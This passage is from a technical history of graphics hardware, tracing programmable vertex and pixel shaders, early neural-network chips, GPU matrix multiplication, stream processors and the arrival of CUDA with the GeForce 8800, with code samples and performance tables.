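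Programmers got around this by drawing the same surface several times. One layer might hold a picture of bricks and the next a picture of the light falling on the wall, which the chip multiplied with the bricks already in the frame buffer. Montrym and Moreton call this approach "pixel painting". They write that chip designers around 2001 could either put fast memory on the chip and paint even more of these simple layers, or let programs calculate each pixel better and paint fewer layers. Sony's PlayStation 2 had taken the first approach. If PC graphics had followed it, graphics chips would have been much less useful for anything besides graphics.

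Manufacturers could also have wired in each new effect as an option, but ten options that a game can switch on or off give 1,024 combinations, all of which have to work. Researchers were also publishing new graphics techniques almost weekly, according to Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* (2018). Hard-wired chips were cheaper and easier to control, but they would always be out of date.

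### Programs for vertices, 2001

Nvidia's GeForce 3, released in 2001, let programmers replace the hardwired vertex calculations with a program of up to 128 instructions. Each instruction worked on registers (small stores inside the processor) that held four floating-point numbers. One instruction multiplied two sets of four numbers pair by pair and added the products. This computed one row of the vertex transform, so the whole transform took four instructions, and the programmer could add other steps before or after it.

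Suppose a game needs a flag that waves in the wind. With fixed circuits, the CPU has to move all the vertices of the flag and send them to the card again for every picture. With a vertex program, the card keeps the flat flag in its own memory and the CPU sends only the time. For each vertex, the program works out a wave from the time and the vertex's position along the flag, adds it to the depth coordinate and then does the usual transform. (The GeForce 3 had no instruction for a sine, so programmers approximated one with multiplications and additions.)

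The restrictions on vertex programs were as important as the instructions. A program ran on one vertex at a time. It couldn't read neighbouring vertices or save data for the next one, and it couldn't loop or branch, so every vertex took the same number of steps. Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton (2001), in *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine*, explain that this kept the parallelism that earlier approaches to programmability had sacrificed. Because no vertex depended on another, the chip could work on several at once without programmers having to divide up the work themselves, as they usually do on a parallel computer. The GeForce4 had two vertex units and ATI's Radeon 9700 had four, and programs written for one unit ran on all of them without changes.

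### What 8-bit colour couldn't do

Pixels were harder to program than vertices because there were many more of them and their arithmetic was crude. The GeForce 3 let programmers arrange a short series of pixel operations, but the colour values had only about as much precision as the frame buffer's 256 levels, which was enough for a finished picture but not for the calculations needed to produce it.

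Take a shiny metal ball with a highlight that depends on the cosine raised to the power of 50. The cosine is 1 at the centre of the highlight and falls off smoothly around it. If the chip can store only 256 levels, the values next to 1 are 254/255, 253/255 and 252/255:

| Stored cosine | 255/255 | 254/255 | 253/255 | 252/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the highlight | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

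There is nothing in between, so the smooth highlight turns into a set of rings.

Errors also built up from layer to layer. If one layer darkens two shades, 100 and 105, to a twentieth, the results are 5 and 5.25, and the chip stores both as 5. When a later layer makes the picture twenty times brighter, both become 100. The brightness scale also stopped at 1, so the chip stored both a white wall and the sun as 1. Behind dark glass that lets through a tenth of the light, both come out at 0.1. Eight bits were also too few for looking up textures, because an 8-bit result can pick out only 256 positions across an image that may be 1,024 pixels wide.

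Floating-point numbers solve all of these problems, because they can be very large or very small while keeping about the same relative precision. ATI's Radeon 9700, which went on sale in August 2002, was the first PC graphics card to use them throughout its pixel programs. Its numbers had 24 bits, with steps of about 1/65,000 for values just above 1. The team from ArtX, a company of former Silicon Graphics engineers that ATI had bought in 2000, led the chip's design. Nvidia's GeForce FX offered a choice of 16 or 32 bits. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit*, which Nvidia scientists helped write, credits the GeForce FX with introducing programmable pixel shaders in 2002 and leaves out the Radeon, but GeForce FX cards didn't reach shops until early 2003.

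The new chips could also store results as floating-point numbers and use them as a texture in a later step. A picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels takes 12.6 megabytes with four 32-bit numbers per pixel, compared with 3.1 megabytes with four 8-bit numbers, so games used this sparingly. But the card could now run a calculation through many steps without rounding the results to 256 levels after each one, which mattered a great deal to people who wanted to use the chips for work other than graphics.

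### Shading languages

Early vertex programs were lists of machine-level instructions, which are tedious to write. Film studios had long had an easier way to describe how surfaces look. In 1984 Robert Cook, who worked in the Lucasfilm computer division that Catmull ran, proposed giving each material its own small calculation instead of using one formula for everything. The division became Pixar two years later, and its RenderMan software turned the idea into a programming language, which Pat Hanrahan and Jim Lawson described in 1990. An artist could write a few lines for brass or wet stone, and RenderMan applied them wherever that material appeared. The software ran on ordinary CPUs, and a single film frame could take hours.

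Several groups tried to run shaders like RenderMan's in real time. In 1998, Marc Olano and Anselmo Lastra at the University of North Carolina got a shading language much like RenderMan's to run on PixelFlow, the successor to Pixel-Planes 5. Two years later, engineers at Silicon Graphics showed that a compiler could break a RenderMan shader into a long series of ordinary OpenGL drawing steps. This worked on hardware without programmable shaders, but each step had to read and write the whole surface in the frame buffer.

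Hanrahan had moved to Stanford, where he, Kekoa Proudfoot, William Mark and others presented a real-time shading language in 2001. The programmer wrote one program, and the compiler sorted its parts by how often they had to run. The colour of a lamp is the same for a whole object, so the CPU could calculate it once. The direction from the surface to the lamp changes gradually across the surface, so the vertex unit could calculate it. Only the remaining steps had to run at every pixel.

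Mark then worked with Nvidia on Cg ("C for graphics"), which came out in 2002. Nvidia developed it in cooperation with Microsoft, whose own version for Direct3D, HLSL, is nearly identical. 3Dlabs proposed a similar language, GLSL, for OpenGL, and the standard's governing group approved it in 2003. All three look like C, a widely used general-purpose language. Cg's designers deliberately left out RenderMan's special treatment of lights and surfaces, so a Cg program is just a function that takes numbers and returns numbers.

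Here is a pixel shader that gives a surface the two flat tones of a cartoon. It would work in Cg or HLSL:

```
float4 main(float3 normal : TEXCOORD0,
            float2 uv     : TEXCOORD1,
            uniform float3    light,
            uniform sampler2D paint) : COLOR
{
    float3 n = normalize(normal);
    float  b = dot(n, light);
    float  tone = (b > 0.5) ? 1.0 : 0.4;
    return tone * tex2D(paint, uv);
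}
```

The chip interpolates the first two inputs from the triangle's corners for each pixel: `normal` is Phong's interpolated surface normal, and `uv` is the position in the texture. The inputs marked `uniform` stay the same for the whole object. The first line of the calculation stretches the normal back to length 1. The second finds the cosine of the angle between the normal and the light. The third sets the tone to full brightness if the cosine is above 0.5, which means the surface is turned less than 60 degrees from the light, and to 40 per cent otherwise. The last line looks up the surface's colour in the texture and multiplies it by the tone.

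Nothing in the program mentions the screen or contains a loop over its pixels. The driver translates the program into the chip's own instructions, and the chip runs it once for every pixel of every triangle that uses it. If everything in a scene uses this shader and an average of three surfaces cover each pixel, as the 1974 survey assumed, then:

```
1,024 × 768 pixels × 3 surfaces × 60 pictures = 142 million runs per second
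8 pixel units × 325 million cycles            = 2,600 million cycles per second
2,600 / 142                                   = about 18 cycles per run
```

The second line is for the Radeon 9700. This shader needs fewer than a dozen instructions, so eighteen cycles are enough, but only if the chip never stalls.

### Other pixels to work on while memory responds

A pixel unit would have to wait at the texture lookup in the last line, because the texture is in separate memory chips and the colour might arrive 200 cycles after the request. A unit that simply waited would finish at most 1.6 million lookups a second instead of 325 million.

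This delay is a separate problem from how much data the memory can deliver each second. LSU's *Case Study* (2010) gives 8 gigabytes a second for a GeForce 3 model, which at 142 million runs a second is about 56 bytes per run. That is enough for a few texture colours, a depth comparison and the result. A cache on the chip reduces the delay, since neighbouring pixels often use the same part of a texture, but the first pixel to need that part still has to wait.

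CPU designers deal with this delay mainly by adding larger caches. Graphics designers had another option, because a picture contains hundreds of thousands of pixels and the chip can work on them in almost any order. In fixed-function chips, a pixel unit could request a colour, put the half-finished pixel in a queue and start on the next one without waiting. The first colour arrived after 200 cycles, just as its pixel reached the front of the queue. Each pixel still took more than 200 cycles, but from then on the unit could finish one every cycle. Homan Igehy and colleagues at Stanford published a design of this kind in 1998.

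Programmable shaders made the queue more complicated. A shader might look up a bump pattern, use it to tilt the surface normal, calculate the direction of the reflection, and then look up that direction in a picture of the surroundings. The second lookup can't begin until the first has finished, so a pixel may have to stop several times partway through its program. While a pixel waits, the chip has to keep its intermediate results and switch to other pixels. Each half-finished pixel has its own registers and place in the program, so it is essentially what programmers call a thread.

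The number of threads a chip needs depends on how long each lookup takes. Eight pixel units that each start one lookup per cycle, with a delay of 200 cycles, need 1,600 pixels in progress to stay busy. If each pixel uses four registers of 16 bytes, the chip needs about 100 kilobytes of register storage. If a shader needs eight registers, the same storage holds only 800 pixels, and the units may sit idle about half the time. For this reason, shaders that used more than a few registers ran much more slowly on the GeForce FX. GPU programmers today still have to watch how many registers each thread uses.

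Burton Smith's HEP, a supercomputer from 1982, hid memory delays this way before graphics chips did, by switching to a different sequence of instructions on every cycle. It sold only a handful of units, partly because few programs of the time could be split into enough independent pieces to keep it busy.

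## Neural networks written as graphics programs, 2001–2006

Neural networks split into many independent pieces, and around 1990 several companies built parallel chips for them that had nothing to do with graphics. The simplest designs multiplied with electric currents. Each input is a voltage, and each weight is a resistor that lets more or less current through. The resulting current is the product of the input and the weight, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so one wire delivers a weighted sum. Bell Labs built a 12 by 12 grid of such resistors in 1986. Yann LeCun, who joined the group in 1988 and developed convolutional networks there, writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* (2019) that nobody could reprogram the grid, and that the amplifiers and converters around it would have cancelled out the benefit of such small resistors.

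Intel's ETANN chip, announced in 1989, had 10,240 adjustable weights, stored in memory that kept its contents when the power was off. Holler, one of its designers, gives its speed as 2 billion multiplications a second, with a precision of about six bits, or 64 levels. The chip only ran networks, so a PC had to calculate the weight changes during training. The Computer History Museum quotes the columnist John Dvorak as saying "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing," and knows of at least one attempt to use the chip, in a missile seeker.

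ANNA, a later Bell Labs chip, also ran networks with analogue arithmetic. It could process a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond. LeCun says it was about 500 times as fast as the best workstations and nearly as accurate at reading handwritten postcodes.

CNAPS, from Adaptive Solutions in Oregon, was digital and could train networks as well as run them. Each chip had 64 processors that all received the same instruction, like the pixel processors in Pixel-Planes, and each processor had its own 4 kilobytes of memory. In *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, McCartor simulated eight chips training a network with 956,000 weights. The simulated chips processed 2,489 examples a second and updated every weight after each example, for a total of 2.4 billion weight updates a second. McCartor gives 50 million updates a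 second for a Cray X-MP supercomputer and 34,000 for a Sun workstation.

None of these chips caught on. The maker of the CNAPS chip went out of business before the launch, Tech Monitor reported. ANNA was nearly used commercially to read envelopes or bank cheques, but its developers dropped it in favour of software on digital signal processors, programmable chips sold for many purposes.

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), estimate that ordinary hardware had become about 30 times as fast in eight years. But a 30-fold gain doesn't make up for a 500-fold lead, so there must have been other reasons. LeCun's explanation is that the speed of the whole system matters more than the speed of the chip. If the network accounts for half the time it takes to read a cheque, and finding and separating the digits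 accounts for the rest, a chip that runs the network 500 times as fast makes the whole job only about twice as fast. Anguita and Valle, in *Perspectives on dedicated hardware implementations* (2001), partly blame the designers, who simplified the algorithms to fit their chips and usually didn't test the results thoroughly on real problems.

The criticism that dedicated chips are inflexible applies less to CNAPS, because Hammerstrom and Tahara (1991) put flexibility first among its design goals, but even a flexible chip needs software and users. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, write that dedicated hardware "most often ends up in disaster" because it is expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three had been through several such projects. They add that researchers can't share their programs with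 anyone who lacks the same machine. They recommended graphics cards instead, because every PC by then had a graphics chip and even a high-end card cost only $200 to $500.

### A matrix product drawn as a picture

A graphics card in 2001 accepted only drawing commands, so a program that used one to multiply matrices had to express the calculation as drawing a picture. Larsen and McAllister (2001), at the University of North Carolina, showed how to do this with texture mapping and blending in *Fast Matrix Multiplies Using Graphics Hardware*. The card could already multiply two textures together, as games did to show light on a brick wall, and add a new layer to the image in the frame buffer.

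Take two small matrices, with each number stored as the brightness of a pixel:

```
W = 0.5  0.25        X = 0.4  0.8
    0.2  0.4             0.6  0.2
```

The program draws a square of two by two pixels. It stretches the first column of W sideways across the square, stretches the first row of X downwards, and has the card multiply the two. It then draws a second layer in the same way from the second column of W and the second row of X, and the card adds it to the first:

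```
              layer 1          layer 2          sum
top row     0.20  0.40   +   0.15  0.05   =   0.35  0.45
bottom row  0.08  0.16   +   0.24  0.08   =   0.32  0.24
```

The four grey pixels in the frame buffer hold the product of W and X. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices would take a thousand layers of a million pixels each.

Larsen and McAllister called this forward-looking research because the cards weren't precise enough for most uses. If a thousand layers can add up to at most 1, the average layer can contribute only 0.001, which a card with 256 levels of brightness rounds to zero. The format also couldn't represent negative numbers, which neural networks need for their weights.

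Floating-point pixel shaders, which arrived in 2002, removed both limits. They also allowed the card to add up several products before it wrote anything to memory. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, describe a method they took from A. Moravanszky, who had published it the year before:

1. The program copies W and X into two textures.
2. It draws a rectangle with one pixel for each entry of the result. There is nothing to see in this rectangle, but drawing it makes the card run the pixel shader once per entry.
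3. Each corner of the rectangle carries texture coordinates that point to a row of W and a column of X. The card interpolates them, as it would to drape a photograph over a wall, so every pixel receives the right row and column.
4. The shader looks up the numbers in that row and column, multiplies them in pairs and adds the products. It returns the sum as the pixel's colour.
5. The program uses the finished picture as a texture for the next layer of the network, or copies it back to the computer's main memory.

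For the two matrices above, the shader could look like this:

```
float4 main(float2 pos : TEXCOORD0,
            uniform sampler2D W,
            uniform sampler2D X) : COLOR
{
    float a = tex2D(W, float2(0.25, pos.y)).x
            * tex2D(X, float2(pos.x, 0.25)).x;
    float b = tex2D(W, float2(0.75, pos.y)).x
            * tex2D(X, float2(pos.x, 0.75)).x;
    return a + b;
}
```

The numbers 0.25 and 0.75 are the coordinates of the pixel centres in a texture two pixels wide, because a texture's coordinates run from 0 to 1 however many pixels it has.

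Real programs were harder to write. A shader could contain only a limited number of instructions and texture lookups, so a long sum took several rounds of drawing. Each pixel also had four components, meant for red, green, blue and transparency. Programmers stored a number in each one to avoid wasting three quarters of the hardware, and then had to keep track of which component held which matrix entry.

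### Brook and the shortage of data

Ian Buck and a small group at Stanford had been trying out calculations like this since about 2000, when a pixel program might be four or eight instructions long. According to The Next Platform, they got the GPU to multiply matrices by having it draw a triangle. These programs ran fast but were very hard to write, and few people knew both computer graphics and a subject such as molecular dynamics. To make the programming easier, the group developed Brook, a language based on C, which they presented in 2004.

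In Brook, the programmer stores data in streams, which are collections of items of the same type, and writes kernels, which are functions that the machine applies to every item. This kernel multiplies each number in one stream by a constant and adds the matching number from another:

```
kernel void scale_add(float a, float x<>, float y<>,
                      out float result<>)
{
    result = a * x + y;
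}
```

The angle brackets mark the streams. Brook's compiler turned the kernel into a pixel shader. Its supporting software stored the streams as textures and drew the rectangle when the program called the kernel, so the programmer did not have to handle any geometry. To add up a whole stream, the programmer wrote a special kernel called a reduction, which Brook carried out in several rounds of drawing.

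Brook couldn't remove the hardware's limits. A kernel couldn't choose where to write its result, because a pixel shader could only set the colour of its own pixel. A pixel also couldn't pass a number to its neighbour, which was a serious handicap for matrix multiplication. Three of Brook's developers, Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan, were surprised to find that even nearly optimal GPU programs used the GPU much less efficiently than good CPU programs used the CPU (*Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, 2004).

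In theory, multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices allows 333 multiply-adds for each number moved, but only if the chip keeps the numbers close to its arithmetic units and reuses them. The shader above fetches two numbers for every multiply-add. Pixels in the same row of the output all use the same row of W, but the shader fetches that row again for each one. If each pixel holds a 2×2 block of the matrix, two lookups bring in eight numbers, which are enough for eight multiply-adds. This doubles the ratio to one multiply-add per number fetched, which is still very low. A CPU program can keep four numbers from a column of W and four from a row of X in registers and multiply each of the first four by each of the second, which gives 16 multiply-adds for eight numbers.

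GPUs had a small cache for textures, so many of these fetches never reached the outside memory. But Fatahalian and colleagues found that the connection between the cache and the arithmetic units was itself too slow. A GPU could do more arithmetic per clock cycle than a CPU but fetch less data from its nearest cache. It suited calculations that use each number once or twice, as most shaders do, and had trouble with ones that reuse the same numbers many times. Hall, Carr and Hart (2003), in *Cache and bandwidth aware matrix multiplication on the GPU*, had already designed their method around this kind of limit, but the lack of a way for pixels to share data restricted what programmers could do.

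### Finding text with a Radeon 9700 Pro

People ran neural networks on graphics hardware before shaders existed. A later Microsoft patent cites a 1998 conference paper by Bohn on Kohonen maps, a kind of network that places similar inputs near one another. The first of the better-known shader experiments, by Oh and Jung at Soongsil University in Seoul, used a network to find text in pictures. The network used a window of 11 by 11 pixels to classify a pixel as part of a letter or not. Each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) had only 30 neurons.

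A single window would have given the card very little to do. But a picture contains a window for almost every pixel, and no window has to wait for another, so Oh and Jung collected a large number of them and processed them together as one matrix. They only ran the network on the card and did not train it there. On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, they reported a 20-fold speedup over a CPU:

| Step | Time |
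|---|---|
| Creating the textures (GPU) | 0.469 |
| Matrix multiplication (GPU) | 0.030 |
| Function applied to each output (GPU) | 0.031 |
| The whole task on the CPU | 11.743 |

The card spent 88 per cent of its time getting the data into textures and the remaining 12 per cent running the neural network. A second paper from 2004, *Implementation of Neural Networks using GPU*, reports a speedup of about 30 times with a Radeon 9800 XT and no loss of accuracy.

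These figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage. Oh and Jung don't name the CPU or describe the program it ran. Fatahalian and colleagues' results make it hard to believe that a card of that generation could multiply matrices 20 times as fast as a well-written CPU program. A simple CPU program that processed one window at a time would explain much of the gap.

### Training on a GeForce 6800 Ultra

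Steinkraus and Patrice Simard at Microsoft, with Buck, went further and trained a network on the card. Their paper came out in 2005, but the related patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, has a priority date of December 2003. The network had two layers of weights and learned to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels.

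The weights stayed on the card throughout, because the connection to the CPU was slow, especially for data coming back. The CPU prepared the pictures, shifting and rotating them slightly to add variety, and sent them to the card 1,000 at a time. For each picture, the card ran about twenty different shaders, some more than once, for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. The backward pass needs the weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. This was easy on the GPU, since a shader only had to swap the x and y coordinates when it looked up a weight.

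The paper compares the cards with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in two ways, once with Microsoft's own program and once with Intel's Math Kernel Library, a collection of carefully tuned matrix routines. Converted to pictures per second, the training results are:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Pentium 4, own program | Pentium 4, Intel's library | GeForce 6800 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 1,050 | 650 |
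| 600 | 165 | 363 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 196 | 294 |

Steinkraus and colleagues' main result was a speedup of more than three times, measured on their largest network against their own CPU program. Compared with Intel's library, the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast, and it was considerably slower for the smallest network. They suspected that the cards could do better. Neither Nvidia nor ATI had published how their caches worked, so the programmers had to guess.

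ATI's Radeon X800 trained the largest network seven times as fast as the paper's own CPU program, but the result was unusable, with about twice as many errors. Like the Radeon 9700, it used 24-bit numbers, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even after a thousand such additions that should bring it to 1.005. The GeForce used 32 bits and trained as accurately as the CPU. Running a trained network doesn't involve these small adjustments, so the Radeon was accurate enough for that task, and it was 3.4 times as fast as the Pentium. This was the GPU's clearest advantage in the paper, because Intel's library hardly helped the CPU with that task.

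The old neural chips look surprisingly good beside these numbers. The largest network had about 794,000 weights, so its training speeds can be converted into weight updates and set against the ones McCartor gave:

| Machine | Weight updates per second |
|---|---|
| Cray X-MP | 50 million |
| Pentium 4, own program | 71 million |
| Pentium 4, Intel's library | 155 million |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 233 million |
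| Eight CNAPS chips (simulated) | 2,379 million |

A CNAPS board from the early 1990s would still have been ten times as fast as the GeForce. The comparison is rough, because CNAPS used 16-bit whole numbers and McCartor's network had a different shape. But the gap is large, plausibly because of where the weights were stored. The board's eight chips had 2 megabytes of memory beside their processors, just enough for all 956,000 weights, while the GeForce had to fetch its weights from separate memory chips. It had to fetch them again for each picture, because Steinkraus and colleagues changed the weights after every picture, which they considered best for handwriting. Larger batches would have let the GeForce reuse each weight many times.

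### Convolution as a matrix product

Simard's group next turned to convolutional networks, which reuse weights even within a single picture. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, trained such networks on a GPU and also ran them there. They first rearranged convolution so that it became an ordinary matrix product. Suppose that a set of 2 by 2 weights slides across a picture of 3 by 3 pixels. It fits in four positions, and the program writes out the pixels under each position as one row:

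```
picture      unrolled         weights    result
1 2 3        1  2  4  5          1          6
4 5 6        2  3  5  6     ×    0     =    8
7 8 9        4  5  7  8          0         12
             5  6  8  9          1         14
```

This arrangement takes more memory, because most pixels now appear more than once. In this example, nine numbers become 16. In a network that Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used in 2003, a 5 by 5 set of weights moves two pixels at a time across a 29 by 29 pixel picture, so 841 numbers become 4,225. The advantage is that the program can put each additional set of weights in another column and process them all in one matrix multiplication, using routines that other people have already tuned. The backward pass works the same way.

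With unrolling and tuned CPU routines, the networks ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as with a straightforward program. The GPU version ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the straightforward program, so its advantage over tuned CPU code was again modest, probably around a third.

Much of the work on the GPU version went into avoiding rounds of drawing, since each one added a fixed overhead. According to OpenGenus's summary, the program added up long lists of numbers by replacing groups of them with their sums in each round. Groups of ten worked best, so a thousand numbers became a hundred, then ten, then one. *Training convolutional neural networks on graphics processing units* (Puri, 2010), a patent Microsoft applied for in August 2005, describes the drawing as a single triangle that covers the whole output area.

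### Why few researchers switched

A speedup of 1.5 over a good CPU library was a weak reason to learn shader programming. At the speeds Steinkraus and colleagues measured, a hundred passes through MNIST with their largest network would take about eight and a half hours with Intel's library and a little under six on the GeForce, so a researcher could run the program overnight either way.

The difference would have mattered more with a bigger dataset, as it already did at Microsoft, where researchers took from one to more than three weeks to train a handwriting recogniser, depending on the language. Few other groups had that much data. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt thought MNIST was too small for most methods to learn from properly, and they got their best result, an error rate of 0.4 per cent, by bending and stretching the digits to create more examples. LeCun says that before the internet,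 large datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition.

Neural networks were also out of fashion, and many researchers had given them up for support vector machines, a rival method for sorting data into classes. In 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading conference in the field, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Papers on support vector machines were more likely to be accepted. The GPU suited neural networks, but Steinkraus and colleagues had rejected support vector machines for it because these fetched too much data from memory.

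Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiments had to deal with about twenty shaders, data packed into colours, and caches whose details the manufacturers kept secret. LeCun argues that for a method to spread, researchers need suitable hardware and simple, open-source software as well as good results. In 2005 the hardware was nearly suitable. Steinkraus and colleagues expected their advantage to grow, since the latest generation of cards was twice as fast as the previous one and could still run code written for it. By then Buck had left Stanford for Nvidia, where he led a small team trying to make the chips easier to use for work other than graphics.

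## Stream processing, the GeForce 8800 and CUDA, 1997–2008

While Ian Buck's group at Stanford was getting game cards to multiply matrices, its programs were slowed because data reached the arithmetic units too slowly to keep them busy. Another Stanford group, led by the computer architect William Dally, was designing a chip to address that problem in a project he called Imagine. Computer Graphics World says the project began at MIT in 1995, before Dally moved to Stanford, while other accounts date it from 1997.

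By then arithmetic used much less energy than moving numbers across a chip. *Merrimac* (2003), by Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues, gives figures for both. A unit that multiplies and adds 64-bit numbers took up less than a square millimetre, so more than 200 fitted on a chip that cost under $100 to make. One operation used 50 picojoules. Fetching its three numbers from 15 millimetres away, about the width of the chip, used 1,000 picojoules, but fetching them from 0.15 millimetres away used only 10. A designer could therefore add arithmetic units at little extra cost, as long as most of the numbers they needed were close by. General-purpose processors used much less of the chip for arithmetic. On Intel's Itanium 2, arithmetic units and their registers occupied only 6.5 per cent of the chip, according to *Programmable Stream Processors* (2003), by Kapasi, Rixner, Dally and colleagues.

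### Keeping results on the chip

Imagine's programs consisted of kernels and streams. Brook has the same two ideas because Stanford first developed it for stream processors. A kernel on Imagine could read and write only its own streams, so a program had to spell out in advance which data each step would use. The hardware stored the data at three levels:

1. Small sets of registers next to the arithmetic units held the numbers that a kernel was working on. They had room for only 9.5 kilobytes in total but could deliver 1,570 gigabits a second.
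2. A 128-kilobyte store elsewhere on the chip held whole streams between one kernel and the next. It delivered 92 gigabits a second.
3. Separate memory chips held everything else and delivered 17 gigabits a second.

The middle level is the unusual one. Dally and colleagues show its effect with an invented program that updates the cells of a grid, as a simulation of air flow might. Each cell goes through four kernels:

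| Kernel | Operations per cell | Numbers in and out |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 12 |
| Second | 100 | 14 |
| Third | 70 | 15 |
| Fourth | 80 | 9 |
| Total | 300 | 50 |

If every kernel fetches its input from the memory chips and writes its output back there, the program moves 50 numbers for 300 operations. With the on-chip store, only the original cell, a few values from a table and the final result travel to or from memory, 12 numbers in all:

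```
results go out to memory:   300 / 50 =  6 operations per number moved
results stay on the chip:   300 / 12 = 25 operations per number moved
```

A whole grid won't fit in the store, so the program works through it in strips of about a thousand cells. While the kernels process one strip, the chip loads the next and writes back the one before. Brook programs on game cards had to use a slower method, in which each kernel wrote its results to a texture in the card's memory.

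Real programs kept even more of their traffic on the chip. When Imagine compressed video, 98.7 per cent of its data accesses went to the registers beside the arithmetic units and 0.21 per cent to the memory chips. A cache can also keep recent data close by, but it has to predict what the program will need next and check on every access whether that data is there. Imagine didn't need the circuitry for this because the program specified in advance what data it would need.

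The Imagine prototype had 48 arithmetic units in eight clusters, which all followed the same instructions. Its test socket limited it to 180 MHz, though the chips could run at 288 MHz. At 180 MHz it achieved 40 to 50 per cent of its theoretical peak on floating-point programs. Graphics was one of its intended uses, and *Polygon Rendering on a Stream Architecture* (2000), by Owens, Dally and colleagues, describes a complete polygon renderer written as a series of kernels and tested on a simulated Imagine.

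Merrimac was meant to apply the same design to supercomputing, in machines ranging from a $20,000 workstation to a $20 million system with 8,192 or more processors. The Department of Energy and DARPA paid for part of the work. In simulation, three scientific programs reached between 18 and 52 per cent of the processor's peak speed, but the group never built the machine. Dally (2005) reported quotes of about $6 million from three suppliers to develop the processor, a little less than Nvidia spent on all its research and development in 1997. According to the 2003 paper, Nvidia's NV30, the chip in the GeForce FX, already came close to the cost per calculation that Merrimac's designers thought possible.

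### Three people who went to Nvidia

Buck, a co-author of the Merrimac paper, completed his doctorate in 2004 with the dissertation *Stream Computing on Graphics Hardware*. According to The Next Platform, he took the work to Nvidia that year. KubeDojo's *Chapter 42*, an unsigned online history of CUDA, notes that other sources give 2005. Dally began consulting for Nvidia in 2003 and became its chief scientist in 2009.

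John Nickolls, who directed the architecture of Nvidia's GPUs for general computing, had earlier co-founded MasPar, a company that sold parallel computers with up to 16,384 small processors. The processors in each machine all carried out the same instruction at once, like the pixel processors of Pixel-Planes.

The dates limit how much any of them could have shaped the chip's first plans. According to KubeDojo, Nvidia started work on the chip that became the GeForce 8800 in the summer of 2002, before Dally's consultancy and Buck's arrival. KubeDojo is a weak source, but four years is a plausible development time for a design this new. There was still plenty of time to add to the design after Dally and Buck became involved.

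### One kind of processor for every shader

Earlier chips had separate processors for vertices and pixels, usually about three pixel processors for each vertex processor. No fixed ratio suits every picture. A few large triangles cover many pixels but have few corners, so the vertex processors sit idle. Many small triangles have the opposite effect. Suppose that a chip has eight vertex units and 24 pixel units, that each does one task per microsecond, and that a crowd scene needs 16,000 tasks of each kind:

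```
separate units:  16,000 / 8  = 2,000 microseconds for the vertices
                 16,000 / 24 =   667 microseconds for the pixels
shared units:    32,000 / 32 = 1,000 microseconds for everything
```

The chip with separate units takes twice as long, because its pixel units can't help with the vertices. The two kinds of processor had also become so similar that it was wasteful to design both. Microsoft's next version of Direct3D added a third kind of shader, which works on whole triangles, so a fixed ratio of processors would have been even harder to choose. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008), by four of the GeForce 8800's engineers, gives these reasons and adds that the generality a unified design required "opened the door" to parallel computing. ATI had already used a unified design in Microsoft's Xbox 360 console in 2005.

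The GeForce 8800, released in November 2006, had 128 identical processors in 16 groups of eight, which Nvidia called streaming multiprocessors. The eight processors in a group shared an instruction unit, two units for functions such as sines and square roots, and 16 kilobytes of fast memory. The circuits that turned triangles into pixels and compared depths remained fixed-function.

The GeForce 8800 removed several difficulties that shader programmers had faced in 2005. Each processor handled one number at a time instead of four, so programmers no longer had to pack their data into the four components of a colour. Nvidia made this change because shaders had come to use fewer four-part calculations. A program could write to any address in the card's memory, while a pixel shader could only set its own pixel. Shared memory let programs running side by side exchange numbers without sending them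 off the chip.

### Warps of 32 threads

A thread on this chip is one run of a program for one vertex, one pixel or one item of data. Since eight processors share an instruction unit, the multiprocessor groups threads into sets of 32 called warps, a term from weaving. It issues each instruction to a whole warp, and the eight processors execute it in four cycles. For pixels, a warp consists of eight two-by-two squares.

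The threads in a warp can take different paths through the program, but this slows the warp down. If 20 threads take one branch of ten instructions and the other 12 take another of the same length, the warp runs the two branches in turn, switching off the threads that aren't on the current branch. It therefore needs 20 instructions instead of ten. Different warps can take different branches without this delay.

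Each multiprocessor holds up to 24 warps, or 768 threads, for a total of 12,288 threads on the chip. When one warp waits for memory, the multiprocessor switches to another without delay, as earlier chips did with pixels during a texture lookup. The other 23 warps take 92 cycles to run one instruction each, so if a memory read takes 400 cycles, the processors stay busy as long as each of those warps has about five instructions to run.

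### A C program for one thread

CUDA, which Nvidia announced with the GeForce 8800 and released to developers in 2007, let people program the chip without any drawing commands. Buck says that he and his colleagues had talked to people in many industries and found that nobody wanted to learn a new language, even if the old one left some speed unused. So CUDA was C with a few additions. A programmer writes a kernel as an ordinary function for one thread, and then says how many threads should run it. The Brook kernel from the previous section looks like this in CUDA:

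```
__global__ void scale_add(int n, float a, float *x,
                          float *y, float *result)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        result[i] = a * x[i] + y[i];
}

scale_add<<<3907, 256>>>(1000000, 2.0f, x, y, result);
```

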